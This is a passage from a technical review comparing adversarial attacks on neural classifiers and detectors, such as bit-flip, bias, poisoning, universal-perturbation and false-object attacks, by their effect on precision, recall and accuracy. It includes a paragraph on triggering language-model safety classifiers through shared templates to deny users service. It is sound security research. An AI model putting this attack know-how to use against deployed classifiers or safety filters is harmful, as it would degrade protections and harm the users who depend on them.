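The simplest attack of this kind is the "single bias attack", which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017. It changes only the bias in one class's logit. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the attacker raising this bias for the class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

Increasing the constant b, which shifts the target class's threshold, can't lower that class's recall but can lower its precision. The attacker can also choose the size of the increase. A small increase relabels only borderline examples, while a large enough one gives every example the target's label.

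*SNIFF* (2020) notes that changing a bias in a hidden layer can also work if the network uses ReLUs or a similar activation function, but *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) adds that the change then has to be severe. Liu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *T-BFA* (2020) cites a result in which changing one value redirected all 100 test inputs and left the model 60% accurate.

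Lowering the same bias produces a recall attack. None of these papers calculates how much this reduces accuracy, but if one logit falls and the others stay the same, no correctly classified image of another class can become misclassified, so accuracy falls by at most πR, even if recall drops to zero.

### Three objectives for flipping weights

T-BFA (targeted bit-flip attack) changes weights instead of biases. The network multiplies each weight by a neuron's output, so changing a weight from 85 to −43 lowers the logit a lot for images that strongly activate that neuron and not at all for images that leave it at zero. Flipping bits in weights can therefore be more selective than changing a bias.

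Rakin and colleagues define three versions of the attack, each with its own loss for the attacker to minimise. Here s is the source class, whose images the attacker wants to redirect; r is the class that receives them; and y is an image's true label.

| Version | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| All classes to one | Σ L(f(x), r) over all images |
| One class to another | Σ L(f(x), r) over images of s |
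| One class to another, sparing the rest | Σ L(f(x), r) over images of s, plus Σ L(f(x), y) over all other images |

The first two aims resemble those of Zhao and Lao's poisoning attacks, though the second has no loss term to protect the other classes. The third, which Rakin and colleagues call "stealthy", adds such a term. The attacker needs the model's weights and some test images, but no training data. A search program picks the bit flip that lowers the loss most, keeps it, and repeats until the attack succeeds or stops making progress.

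Most of the bits the attack flips are in the last layer. In two CIFAR-10 networks, the stealthy version flipped bits only in that layer, and the all-to-one version made more than 90% of its flips there. *SANAI* (2026) found 97% of T-BFA's flips in the last layer.

### Turning hens into geese

On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues tested one pair of classes, with hens as the source and geese as the receiving class. Nearly every attack redirected all the intended images. The figures are averages over three runs.

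| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 69.23% | 75.5% | 72.01% |
| All to one: flips | 32.6 | 21 | 17.3 |
| All to one: accuracy left | 0.23% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One to another: flips | 16.7 | 9.33 | 13 |
| One to another: accuracy left | 32.13% | 23.74% | 1.19% |
| Stealthy: flips | 27.3 | 40.33 | 45.33 |
| Stealthy: accuracy left | 59.48% | 58.33% | 33.99% |

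In all three networks, redirecting one class took fewer flips than redirecting every class. The stealthy version, which redirects one class while sparing the others, took more flips than redirecting one class without that constraint. It also took more than redirecting every class on ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2, but fewer on ResNet-18.

The stealthy version's average flip counts are imprecise, however. For ResNet-34, the mean was 40 flips with a standard deviation of about 30, so at least one of the three runs succeeded with no more than 23 flips, about as many as the all-to-one attack. The accuracy gain over the plain one-to-another version is much clearer, at 27 to 35 points.

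The all-to-one attack is the extreme form of a precision attack. It reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, the level expected of a model that gives every input the same label out of a thousand. The number of bit flips it needs is weak evidence of how many a moderate precision attack would need, and Rakin and colleagues did not test a moderate one.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports something closer to a moderate attack on a language model, which picks each piece of text from a fixed list much as a classifier picks a label. Some single-bit flips that did less damage to accuracy still made the model frequently predict newlines or whitespace.

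### Why the other classes suffered

Hens make up 0.1% of the ImageNet test images, so misclassifying every hen can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Even the stealthy attack lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on ResNet-18, 17.2 on ResNet-34 and 38 on MobileNet-V2, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from other classes.

The choice of objective probably explains part of this. A recall attack succeeds if hens get any wrong label, but T-BFA requires the label "goose". Raising the goose logit for hens is likely to raise it for other images that activate the same neurons. An attacker who only wanted the model to miss hens could lower the hen logit instead. A plain recall attack would therefore probably reduce accuracy less than the T-BFA figures suggest, and it might also need fewer bit flips.

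Sending hens to "goose" is also a precision attack on geese. The test set has 50 images of each, so if all the hens become false geese, the precision of "goose" can't be above 50%, even if the model recognises every real goose and mislabels nothing else as one. Precision was probably far lower in the plain version, which raised the number of misclassified images on ResNet-18 by about 18,550. If the model wrongly labelled just a tenth of that number as geese, precision would fall below 3%. Rakin and colleagues report only accuracy and the share of source images redirected, so the precision is unknown.

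Redirecting a single image lowers accuracy much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, changed only the output weights of the image's true class and of the class they wanted the model to predict. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, this took 7.37 bit flips on average and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. On a smaller ResNet for CIFAR-10, it took 5.57 flips and lowered accuracy by about four points. The flips probably also redirect many similar images, which would lower accuracy more on CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the data, than on ImageNet, where it is about a thousandth.

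### What happened on CIFAR-10

Rakin and colleagues tested many more pairs of classes on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-20, a small network with 8-bit weights, was about 92% accurate before the attacks. The first row below comes from their comparison of ordinary and hardened networks, and the second from a separate test that redirected planes to trucks.

| ResNet-20 test | All to one | One to another | Stealthy |
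|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with hardened networks | 5.2 flips, 10% accuracy left | 4.4 flips, 49% left | 3.6 flips, 66.3% left |
| Planes to trucks | 6.0 flips, 10% left | 2.2 flips, 68.5% left | 4.4 flips, 80.3% left |

The accuracies for the last two versions leave out the source class, so they overstate the model's overall accuracy. If the stealthy attack made the model misclassify every plane and left it 80.3% accurate on the other nine classes, accuracy over all ten would be about 72%.

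In the first row, the stealthy version needed the fewest flips, possibly because the search takes the best single flip at each step without looking ahead, so a different loss can happen to lead it to a shorter path. The stopping rule may also have helped. A run ends when the share of redirected images hasn't changed for three steps, and the stealthy version redirected 99.2% of the images instead of all of them.

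*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) repeated each version of the attack 100 times per setting, with randomly chosen classes. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, redirecting all classes to one took an average of 21.9 bit flips, redirecting one class to another took 13.8, and the stealthy version took 16.3. The three versions ranked in the same order on ImageNet with ResNet-18. Redirecting one class took fewer flips than redirecting everything in six of the eight combinations of network, dataset and weight size, and slightly more in the other two, both VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than the three runs on hens, but it covers only the number of flips, because *DeepNcode* does not report the accuracy left after these attacks.

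Velčický and colleagues also report flip counts several times higher than those of Rakin and colleagues for the same network design, so the number of flips depends heavily on the particular trained model. A low count can also mean that the attack failed. On CIFAR-100, the stealthy attack averaged 4.0 flips against an 8-bit ResNet-18 but redirected only 5.7% of the source images. Velčický and colleagues kept the three-step stopping rule, and most runs evidently ended almost immediately.

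### Whether larger networks keep more accuracy

Rakin and colleagues conclude that larger networks keep more accuracy under the stealthy attack because they have more room to satisfy both parts of the loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after the attack ranged from 31.3% to 88.3% for ResNet-20 (0.27 million parameters) and from 48.3% to 90.1% for VGG-11 (132 million). On ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 (2.1 million) kept 34%, while the two larger ResNets kept 58% to 59%.

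These networks differ in design as well as size, and the two ResNets don't fit the pattern. ResNet-34 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 but lost 17 points, compared with 10 for ResNet-18. Storing each weight with fewer bits also reduces a network's capacity, but that had no consistent effect. When the attacker redirected planes to trucks, the stealthy version left accuracy at 80.3% with 8-bit weights, 68.5% with 6-bit, 12.8% with 4-bit and 84.6% with 2-bit.

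Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by doubling the width of a ResNet while keeping its design the same. They ran the stealthy version of T-BFA against both widths and scored it on 1,000 chosen images.

| Network | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal width | 9.9 | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, double width | 17.9 | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, normal width | 24.6 | 69.5% | 68.7% |
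| ImageNet, double width | 40.2 | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The wider networks lost about a third less accuracy, which supports the conclusion of Rakin and colleagues, but attacking them took 60% to 80% more flips. A larger network may therefore make the attack harder to carry out but also harder to notice once it succeeds.

### How the choice of class changes the cost

The all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 took between 4 and 6.8 flips on ResNet-20, depending on the receiving class. Rakin and colleagues conclude that none of the ten classes was particularly easy or hard to target.

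When the attacker redirects only one class, the number of bit flips needed depends more on the source class than on the receiving class. Published results for all 90 pairs under the plain one-to-another attack average 2.6 flips, with roughly 46% accuracy left on the other nine classes. The averages range from 1.4 flips for cars to 5.2 for ships when grouped by source class, but only from 2.0 to 3.0 when grouped by receiving class.

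The number of flips does not reliably predict how much accuracy is lost. Redirecting cars took the fewest flips and left the highest accuracy, 67% on average. Redirecting ships took the most flips but still left 48%, while redirecting trucks took 3.4 flips and left only 32%. The lowest accuracy in any single case was 11.6%, after trucks were redirected to ships.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) appears to have the latest class-by-class measurements. The attacker also controls training, and prepares a model that behaves normally until one or two bit flips redirect one chosen image. The average number of flips ranged only from 1.17 to 1.94 across pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but the remaining accuracy varied a lot. Dong and colleagues suggest that some images are riskier than others because the model doesn't recognise all classes equally well.

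The 2023 results agree only partly with those from 2020. Redirecting a cat to "plane" did unusual damage in 2023, and in the 2020 tests it left the lowest accuracy of any cat attack, at 19.4%. Redirecting birds did the least damage of any source class in 2023 but was among the most damaging in 2020, when it left only about a third of the other images correctly classified. The two attacks differ in scale and in the networks they used, but an attacker evidently can't assume that redirecting a class will do little damage in one model because it did little in another.

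## Attacking through the inputs while the model stays unchanged

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's training or weights can still choose its inputs. The attacker can lower recall only by disguising real members of the target class, such as actual spam, but can lower precision either by sending other inputs that the model mistakes for the target class or by sending a larger volume of ordinary traffic.

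### How the mix of traffic sets precision

Let F be the false positive rate, the share of examples of other classes that the model labels as the target. Among N inputs, the model correctly labels πRN members of the target class and wrongly gives the label to (1 − π)FN others. Precision is therefore

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

R and F describe the model, while π describes the traffic. For a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives:

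| Class share | Recall | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8.3% | 99.0% |

Precision falls sharply, although the model and its recall stay the same. Accuracy rises because this detector has a lower error rate on other classes (1%) than on the target (10%). On a fixed test set, however, π stays the same and extra false positives usually reduce accuracy.

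Suppose the detector receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 belong to the target class. It raises 1,890 alarms, 900 of them real. To halve its precision, an attacker has to double the number of alarms by adding 1,890 false ones. Ordinary messages set off the detector 1% of the time, so this would take 189,000 more ordinary messages. If the attacker can craft harmless messages that always set it off, 1,890 are enough, which is less than 2% of the original traffic.

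To halve recall, an attacker would have to control and disguise 450 of the 900 messages that the detector now catches. A spammer who sends 5% of all spam can lower a filter's recall by at most 4.5 points, even if all of their messages get through. The spammer may not mind, since they only care about delivering their own spam.

Security research has often assumed an attacker who controls only the data that a working classifier receives. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues model such an attacker, who alters malicious items after weighing the gain from evading detection against what it takes to disguise them. The attacker gains nothing from innocent items. Naveiro and colleagues say this last assumption holds in most security settings, but it excludes attackers who want to cause false alarms.

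### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

Even without an attacker, a rare target class makes high precision difficult. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the precision formula to an imagined network with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. Two intrusions affect ten records each, so π is 0.002%.

If the detector catches every intrusive record and its false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still real. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of real alarms falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. The false positive rate matters so much because nearly all the traffic is harmless. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is is called the base-rate fallacy.

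Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. At the lower false positive rate, the security officer sees two real alarms and one false one. An outsider who set off another 100 false alarms would reduce precision to about 2%, about the same effect as multiplying the detector's false positive rate by 100. The extra events would make up 0.1% of the day's traffic.

The harm depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson also cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. If the staff stop responding, real intrusions succeed even though the detector still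 flags them.

### False alarms for other people

Flooding a detector lowers its precision across all traffic but doesn't change how the model classifies anyone else's messages. In the example with 100,000 messages, an honest sender still has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The attack harms whoever has to deal with the alarms. To get other people's messages blocked, the attacker has to change those messages or the model.

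The difference matters for the safety classifiers that block harmful-looking requests to language models. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 47%. Someone who submits many harmless requests that look dangerous could lower that further and waste reviewers' time, but other users would still get their answers. To deny them service, an attacker would have to put text that triggers the classifier into their requests, for instance through a shared template or document. That would raise the false positive rate for those users without necessarily lowering the classifier's recall.

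### One perturbation for a whole class

Small changes to an image's pixels, often too slight for people to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of such changes that works on many images. An attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to every image a camera sends, without knowing what each picture will show. To target only some classes, the pattern has to make the classifier mislabel images of those classes while it still labels the others correctly.

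In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) built patterns of this kind for groups of classes. Half of the images used to compute each pattern came from the target classes and half from the other classes. One part of the loss lowered the correct class's logit on target images until another class's logit exceeded it, and the other part preserved the model's predictions on the remaining images.

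The second part was necessary. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the pattern on five CIFAR-100 classes alone, average recall fell by 63 points on those classes and by 54 on the other 95. With both parts, it fell by 49 and 17 points respectively. Even then, the five target classes accounted for only about 2.5 of the roughly 18 points of overall accuracy that the model lost.

The imbalance is larger on ImageNet, where the targets were groups of three classes out of 1,000. The best result was for aircraft, where recall fell by 78.7 points, against 16.1 for the other classes. Losing that much recall on three classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.24 points, so nearly all of the 16-point drop in overall accuracy came from classes the attacker wanted to spare. For space objects on one network, the pattern reduced recall almost equally, by 20.0 points for the target classes and 18.5 for the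 others.

The attacker also needs to know the model, or one like it. A pattern computed on VGG16 lowered aircraft recall by 69 points on that network and by 40 on the closely related VGG19, but by only 2 on ResNet50. Patterns computed on ResNets transferred better to the VGG networks.

### Sending one class to another

*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also requires images of the source class to receive one chosen label, the sink. On ImageNet, about 75% of source images received the sink label on average, but so did about 16% of all other images.

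The attack therefore damages the sink's precision far more than the source's recall. In the ImageNet test set, classifying 16% of the other images as the sink produces about 8,000 false positives. Even if the model recognised all 50 real examples of the sink, the sink's precision would be at most about 0.6%.

The attacker can adjust the balance by giving more weight to the part of the loss that protects other classes. Benz and colleagues tested several weights on one network per dataset:

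| Weight on protecting other classes | CIFAR-10: source images moved | CIFAR-10: other images moved | ImageNet: source images moved | ImageNet: other images moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 (default) | 84.6% | 28.0% | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 15.3% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

On ImageNet, doubling the default weight cut the number of other images that moved by more than half, while only two fewer source images reached the sink. The default results therefore understate how selective the attack can be. Still, with 9% of the other images moved, the sink's precision could be at most about 1%.

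The attack was much more selective on German traffic signs. In one test, it moved every "end of previous limitation" sign to the label "end of no passing", along with only 1.1% to 1.6% of other signs. Benz and colleagues suggest that this is because signs of one type look so alike. A printed patch was less selective than a faint pattern over the whole image. In three tests on ImageNet, the patch moved 80% to 96% of source images, along with 42% to 45% of the others.

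A more recent attack, *SingleADV* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024), was designed to redirect one ImageNet class while keeping the model's explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, close to normal. It redirected 74% of source images on average across four networks, but the model still misclassified 33% of the images from other classes. This "leakage rate" was 36% for an earlier attack.

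Abdukhamidov and colleagues call the effect on other classes minimal, but this is hard to judge from the leakage rate. The four networks misclassify about 25% of ImageNet images without any attack. If the leakage rate includes those existing errors, the perturbation raised the error rate by about eight percentage points. If the leakage rate counts only images the networks had classified correctly, accuracy on the other classes fell by about 25 points.

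All these losses depend on the perturbation reaching every input. An attacker who can add it only to images of the source class doesn't reduce the recall of the other classes. Malware authors are usually in this position, since they alter only the malware. Selective patterns are useful mainly to an attacker who has access to the whole stream of inputs but can't sort it by class.

### Making objects vanish or appear

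An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. It considers many candidate boxes, estimates how likely each is to contain an object (the objectness score), and discards those with low confidence. An attacker can make real objects vanish or false ones appear. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *TOG* that vanishing objects mainly reduce recall, while false objects reduce precision. A third attack changes the labels but keeps the boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) associates it with a rise in both false positives and false negatives, as happens when a classifier mistakes one class for another.

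A detector can report dozens of objects in a picture that contains one, whereas a classifier gives each image one label. The lower limit on a classifier's precision therefore doesn't apply to a detector, and only the number of candidate boxes limits the false positives.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares both attacks on the same detectors. The attacker repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the objectness scores in the recall attack and to raise them in the precision attack. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The paper reports results in mean average precision (mAP), which averages a detector's precision over a range of recall levels and then over all classes.

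| Detector and dataset | mAP before | After vanishing attack | After false-object attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), VOC | 83.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.1% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.4% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), COCO | 54.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Neither attack is clearly easier. False objects did more damage on four of the six setups, but the difference was more than about one point only on the two SSD detectors. *TOG* used a different loss for the false-object attack, and there the vanishing attack did more damage on four of five setups. Both attacks also took a similar amount of time per image, under two seconds.

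Because mAP combines precision and recall, a drop in mAP doesn't show whether an attack lowered only one of them. It falls when the detector misses real objects, and also when the detector reports false boxes with high confidence, even if it still finds every real object. Chow and colleagues also counted the reported objects, and confirmed that the number fell sharply under one attack and rose sharply under the other. But their figures cover all classes at once. For a single class, they show an example in which the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still recognises a car in the same picture.

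The 2020 figures come from detectors that are now old, and may not apply to newer ones. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* that existing attacks either work only on convolutional detectors or are weak against those built on transformers, a newer network design. They developed a separate attack for transformers.

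### Why false traffic signs may be easier than hidden ones

In a moving car, hiding a sign is harder than making the system detect a false one, because the car sees each sign many times. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign, while an attacker who wants it to detect a false sign only has to succeed once.

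Suppose that there are n such moments and that the attack works at each with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = qⁿ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten moments and a 90% chance of success at each, hiding a sign works 35% of the time, and showing a false one works almost always. With a 50% chance at each, the figures are 0.1% and 99.9%. Successive views of a sign resemble each other, so the real gap is probably smaller than in this simple model. Wang and colleagues proved that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is never easier than showing a false one. In their numerical analysis, the difference in success rates could exceed 93 percentage points.

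The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks. Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle tested across four models of car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks had to work on unfamiliar commercial models, so memory may not explain all of the difference. The advantage of false signs is supported only by the mathematics, because no matching road test has measured how often they succeed.

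Some defences also cover only one type of attack. *AdROD* (2026) protects camera-based detectors against attacks that hide real objects, but not against attacks that create false ones. Catching false objects would need other checks, such as verifying that an object exists or judging whether it fits its surroundings.

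## How dataset difficulty changes which attack is cheaper

In the 2023 dropout experiments, the precision attack barely worked on MNIST, did moderate damage on CIFAR-10 and did the most on CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their attacks have more effect on larger models and datasets. This suggests that precision attacks work better on difficult data, but data can be difficult in three ways, which affect the two attacks differently.

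On a difficult dataset, the model may make many errors, which gives a precision attack more existing errors to relabel. These errors help a recall attack less, through former false positives that may become correct.

A dataset can also be difficult because it has many classes. If the classes are equally large, going from ten classes to a hundred cuts each class's share of the data from 10% to 1%. Halving a class's recall then lowers accuracy by a tenth as much, and halving its precision takes a tenth as many false positives.

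Finally, difficulty can mean that a model needs a lot of training data to learn a class. This mainly affects how much interference an attack requires. In the partial sample-dropping tests, hiding most of each image lowered recall for planes and apples but barely affected it for zeros.

### The limits for zeros, planes and apples

If the precision attack leaves the true positives unchanged, the cost formulas give the following ranges for the three classes Yuan and colleagues attacked.

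| | MNIST, zeros | CIFAR-10, planes | CIFAR-100, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 2.6% | 17.2% | 39.1% |
| False positives needed for 50% precision | 969 | 845 | 80 |
| Existing errors | 249 | 1,565 | 3,890 |
| Accuracy cost of 50% precision | 7.2 to 9.5 points | 0 to 6.9 points | 0 to 0.6 points |
| Accuracy cost of halving recall | 4.6 to 4.8 points | 2.7 to 4.2 points | 0.2 to 0.4 points |

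On MNIST, the recall attack is cheaper no matter which images the precision attack relabels. On the other two datasets, existing errors could supply all the false positives, so either attack could be cheaper.

For a precision of 50%, the formula for the lowest cost simplifies to

lowest cost = class share − error rate,

or zero if the error rate is larger. The target's own recall cancels out. For zeros, this gives 9.8% − 2.6%, or 7.2 points. With a thousand equal classes, as in ImageNet, the lowest cost is zero unless the model is more than 99.9% accurate.

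The error rate depends on the model as well as the dataset. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks that averaged about 95% recall on CIFAR-10. For those networks, lowering a class's precision to 50% would reduce accuracy by at least 5 points, while halving the recall of an average class would reduce it by at most 4.75. With a better network, CIFAR-10 therefore resembles MNIST, where the recall attack reduces accuracy less in every case.

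An attacker who can't choose which images to relabel won't reach the lowest cost. Suppose that the new false positives are a random sample of the other classes' images, and that the target's recall and precision both equal the overall accuracy, A. The costs are then roughly

precision attack: πA(2A − 1)

recall attack: πA/2.

The two attacks cost the same at an accuracy of 75%, and the precision attack is cheaper below that. The number of classes hardly matters, because a class's share of the data scales both costs equally. If the recall attack also corrects some former false positives, the break-even accuracy is lower. By this rough rule, the recall attack should be cheaper for the CIFAR-10 model, which is 82.8% accurate, and the precision attack should be cheaper for an average class in the CIFAR-100 model, which is 60.9% accurate.

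### What the measured attacks cost

The CIFAR-10 results fit that prediction for severe attacks. In the label-free run that lowered the precision of frogs to 45.2%, overall accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Halving the recall of frogs would have lowered overall accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and halving the recall of planes by at most 4.2. In another run, the precision of horses fell only to 55.7%, but overall accuracy still fell by 4.8 points, more than the 4.3-point drop needed to halve their recall.

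Milder precision and recall attacks reduce accuracy by more similar amounts. The labelled attack on planes lowered precision by 19.5 points and accuracy by 1.5 points. Lowering recall on planes by the same 19.5 points would lower accuracy by 0.4 to 2 points, depending on how many former false positives the model corrected. The precision figure comes from the best of five runs, so it makes that attack look better than it typically is.

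On CIFAR-100, precision fell to 47.1% with no measurable loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that the precision attack reduced accuracy less than a recall attack would, because halving the recall of apples would reduce it by at most 0.4 points, which the experiment couldn't have detected either. Yuan and colleagues tested the recall version of neuron separation only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, citing a lack of time for further variants on CIFAR-100. Their only recall attack on CIFAR-100, sample dropping, removed the class completely instead of halving its recall.

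### Easy and hard classes within one dataset

Difficulty also varies between classes of the same size. Pukowski and Osmani's CIFAR-10 networks recognised 89% of cats, compared with an average of 95%. On CIFAR-100, recall ranged from 51% for boys to 95% for motorcycles. Classes with low recall also tended to have low precision, with correlations of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100.

This makes a hard class a cheaper target for a precision attack in two ways. It has fewer true positives to outnumber, and more false positives to begin with. The clean CIFAR-10 model of Yuan and colleagues illustrates the difference, again assuming that the attacker relabels a random sample:

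| | Cars | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 91.7% | 68.1% |
| Precision before the attack | 92.0% | 68.5% |
| New false positives needed for 50% precision | 837 | 368 |
| Estimated cost of 50% precision | 6.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Highest cost of halving recall | 4.6 points | 3.4 points |

For cars, the recall attack clearly lowers accuracy less than the precision attack does. For deer, the two attacks lower it by about the same amount, although the dataset, network and class share are the same as for cars. The recall attack could still lower accuracy less for deer, because the model had labelled about 313 images of other classes as deer, and correcting them would regain some accuracy.

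Apples are an easy class in a difficult dataset. The clean CIFAR-100 model recognised 80.2% of them, compared with an average of 60.9% across all classes. By the same estimate, lowering their precision to 50% would reduce overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, the same as halving their recall. For an average CIFAR-100 class, lowering precision to 50% would reduce it by about 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 for halving recall. The published experiment therefore used a class that gives a precision attack less of an advantage than usual. Yuan and colleagues report similar trends for other classes but give no CIFAR-100 figures for them.

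Pukowski and Osmani also produced a harmless version of the trade-off by removing easy training images from easy classes and adding images to hard ones. This led the networks to predict the hard classes more often, which raised both true and false positives in those classes, while average precision and recall mostly held steady or improved slightly. The method worked best when the added images were new and difficult, whether real or generated. Adding copies of existing images made little difference. A model can therefore mislabel more images as a hard class without losing overall accuracy, at least when the change is modest and the added images are informative.

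### Testing the explanation from the dropout experiments

Yuan and colleagues give two explanations for the differences between datasets. They argue that MNIST is easier to learn, so the separated neurons must have a stronger effect to change a prediction. They also suggest that complex models and datasets give the attacker more "leeway". More varied inputs make it easier to show or hide a particular signal, and a larger network has more capacity to do well overall while failing on one class.

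Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because almost everything changed at once. The last two rows of this table are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Network | 4 fully connected layers | Small convolutional network | Modified VGG16 |
| Epochs | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
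| Chance that a target image reaches the separated neurons | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Expected number of such images | 2.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Fall in target precision | 2.3 points | 19.5 points | 34.6 points |
| New false positives | 24 | 355 | 92 |
| Share of other classes' images newly mislabelled | 0.3% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Precision fell furthest on CIFAR-100, even though the attack there moved a much smaller share of images than on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference comes from the small number of apples in the CIFAR-100 test set. There are only 100, and the attack added 92 false positives to the existing 18, for a total of 110. If the CIFAR-10 attack had moved only 0.9% of the images from other classes, as the CIFAR-100 attack did, precision for planes would have fallen to about 78% to 80% instead of 65.1%.

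CIFAR-100 images were not necessarily harder to move. The learning rate was ten times lower, which probably weakened the push from each chosen image. The attacked layer was also in a different network, and the layer's width affects the push.

The comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is better because the class count, learning rate and sampling chance were the same. The attack moved about 15 times as large a share of images on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, with only twice as many images training the separated neurons. This supports the idea that easy data require a stronger attack, although the networks also differed. Yuan and colleagues also found that precision on MNIST collapsed only at a higher sampling chance.

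The "leeway" explanation has less support. The attacker used about the same number of target images for both CIFAR datasets, so greater variety in the data can't have changed that number much. Nobody trained a large and a small network on the same dataset under this attack, so the effect of capacity is unknown. Bai and colleagues' bit-flip attacks on wider networks suggest that extra capacity makes an attack less noticeable but not easier to carry out.

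### Why more classes made other attacks harder

Other experiments seem to contradict the arithmetic for large numbers of classes. Rakin and colleagues concluded from their bit-flip experiments that ImageNet's many classes made the attack harder. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao found their attack on a single class slightly less effective on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because sparing the other classes was harder. They suggest that the features of one class become harder to separate from those of the others as the number of classes grows.

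These findings concern the effort an attack takes and the damage it does to other classes. A class's share of the data determines the minimum overall accuracy lost by ruining it, but an attack that also disrupts hundreds of similar classes will lose far more. More classes can therefore lower the minimum loss while making it harder to get near that minimum. This probably affects poisoning and bit flips more than neuron separation, which leaves most of the network to train almost normally.

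The comparison between datasets is also confounded, because Rakin and colleagues used different networks for the two datasets, and they tested only one pair of ImageNet classes. Within CIFAR-10, they found that sending every image to one class consistently took fewer flips on VGG-11 than on ResNet-20, and concluded that the network mattered more than the choice of class. The change of network could therefore also explain some of the difference between datasets.

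Zhao and Lao's precision attack also changed predictions for some classes more easily than for others. Cars and ships were hard to get classified as planes, and both were among the classes that Yuan and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model recognised best. An attack that doesn't affect well-recognised classes will get more of its false positives from poorly recognised ones, where the model already makes more errors.

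### Which examples give way first

Experiments on individual images give more direct evidence, because they can hold the dataset and network constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how difficult each CIFAR-10 test image was by training 100 clean networks and recording how often the networks classified it correctly over 40 epochs. They then slightly altered 1% of the training images, without changing their labels, to make a ResNet-18 give one chosen test image a particular wrong label.

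The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 easiest plane images and 94% of the time on the 50 hardest. It was generally more effective on cats and dogs, which the clean network recognised less well. The gap between easy and hard images depended on the strength of the attack. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the easiest dogs and 99% on the hardest. With 0.1% poisoned, these figures fell to 26% and 66%.

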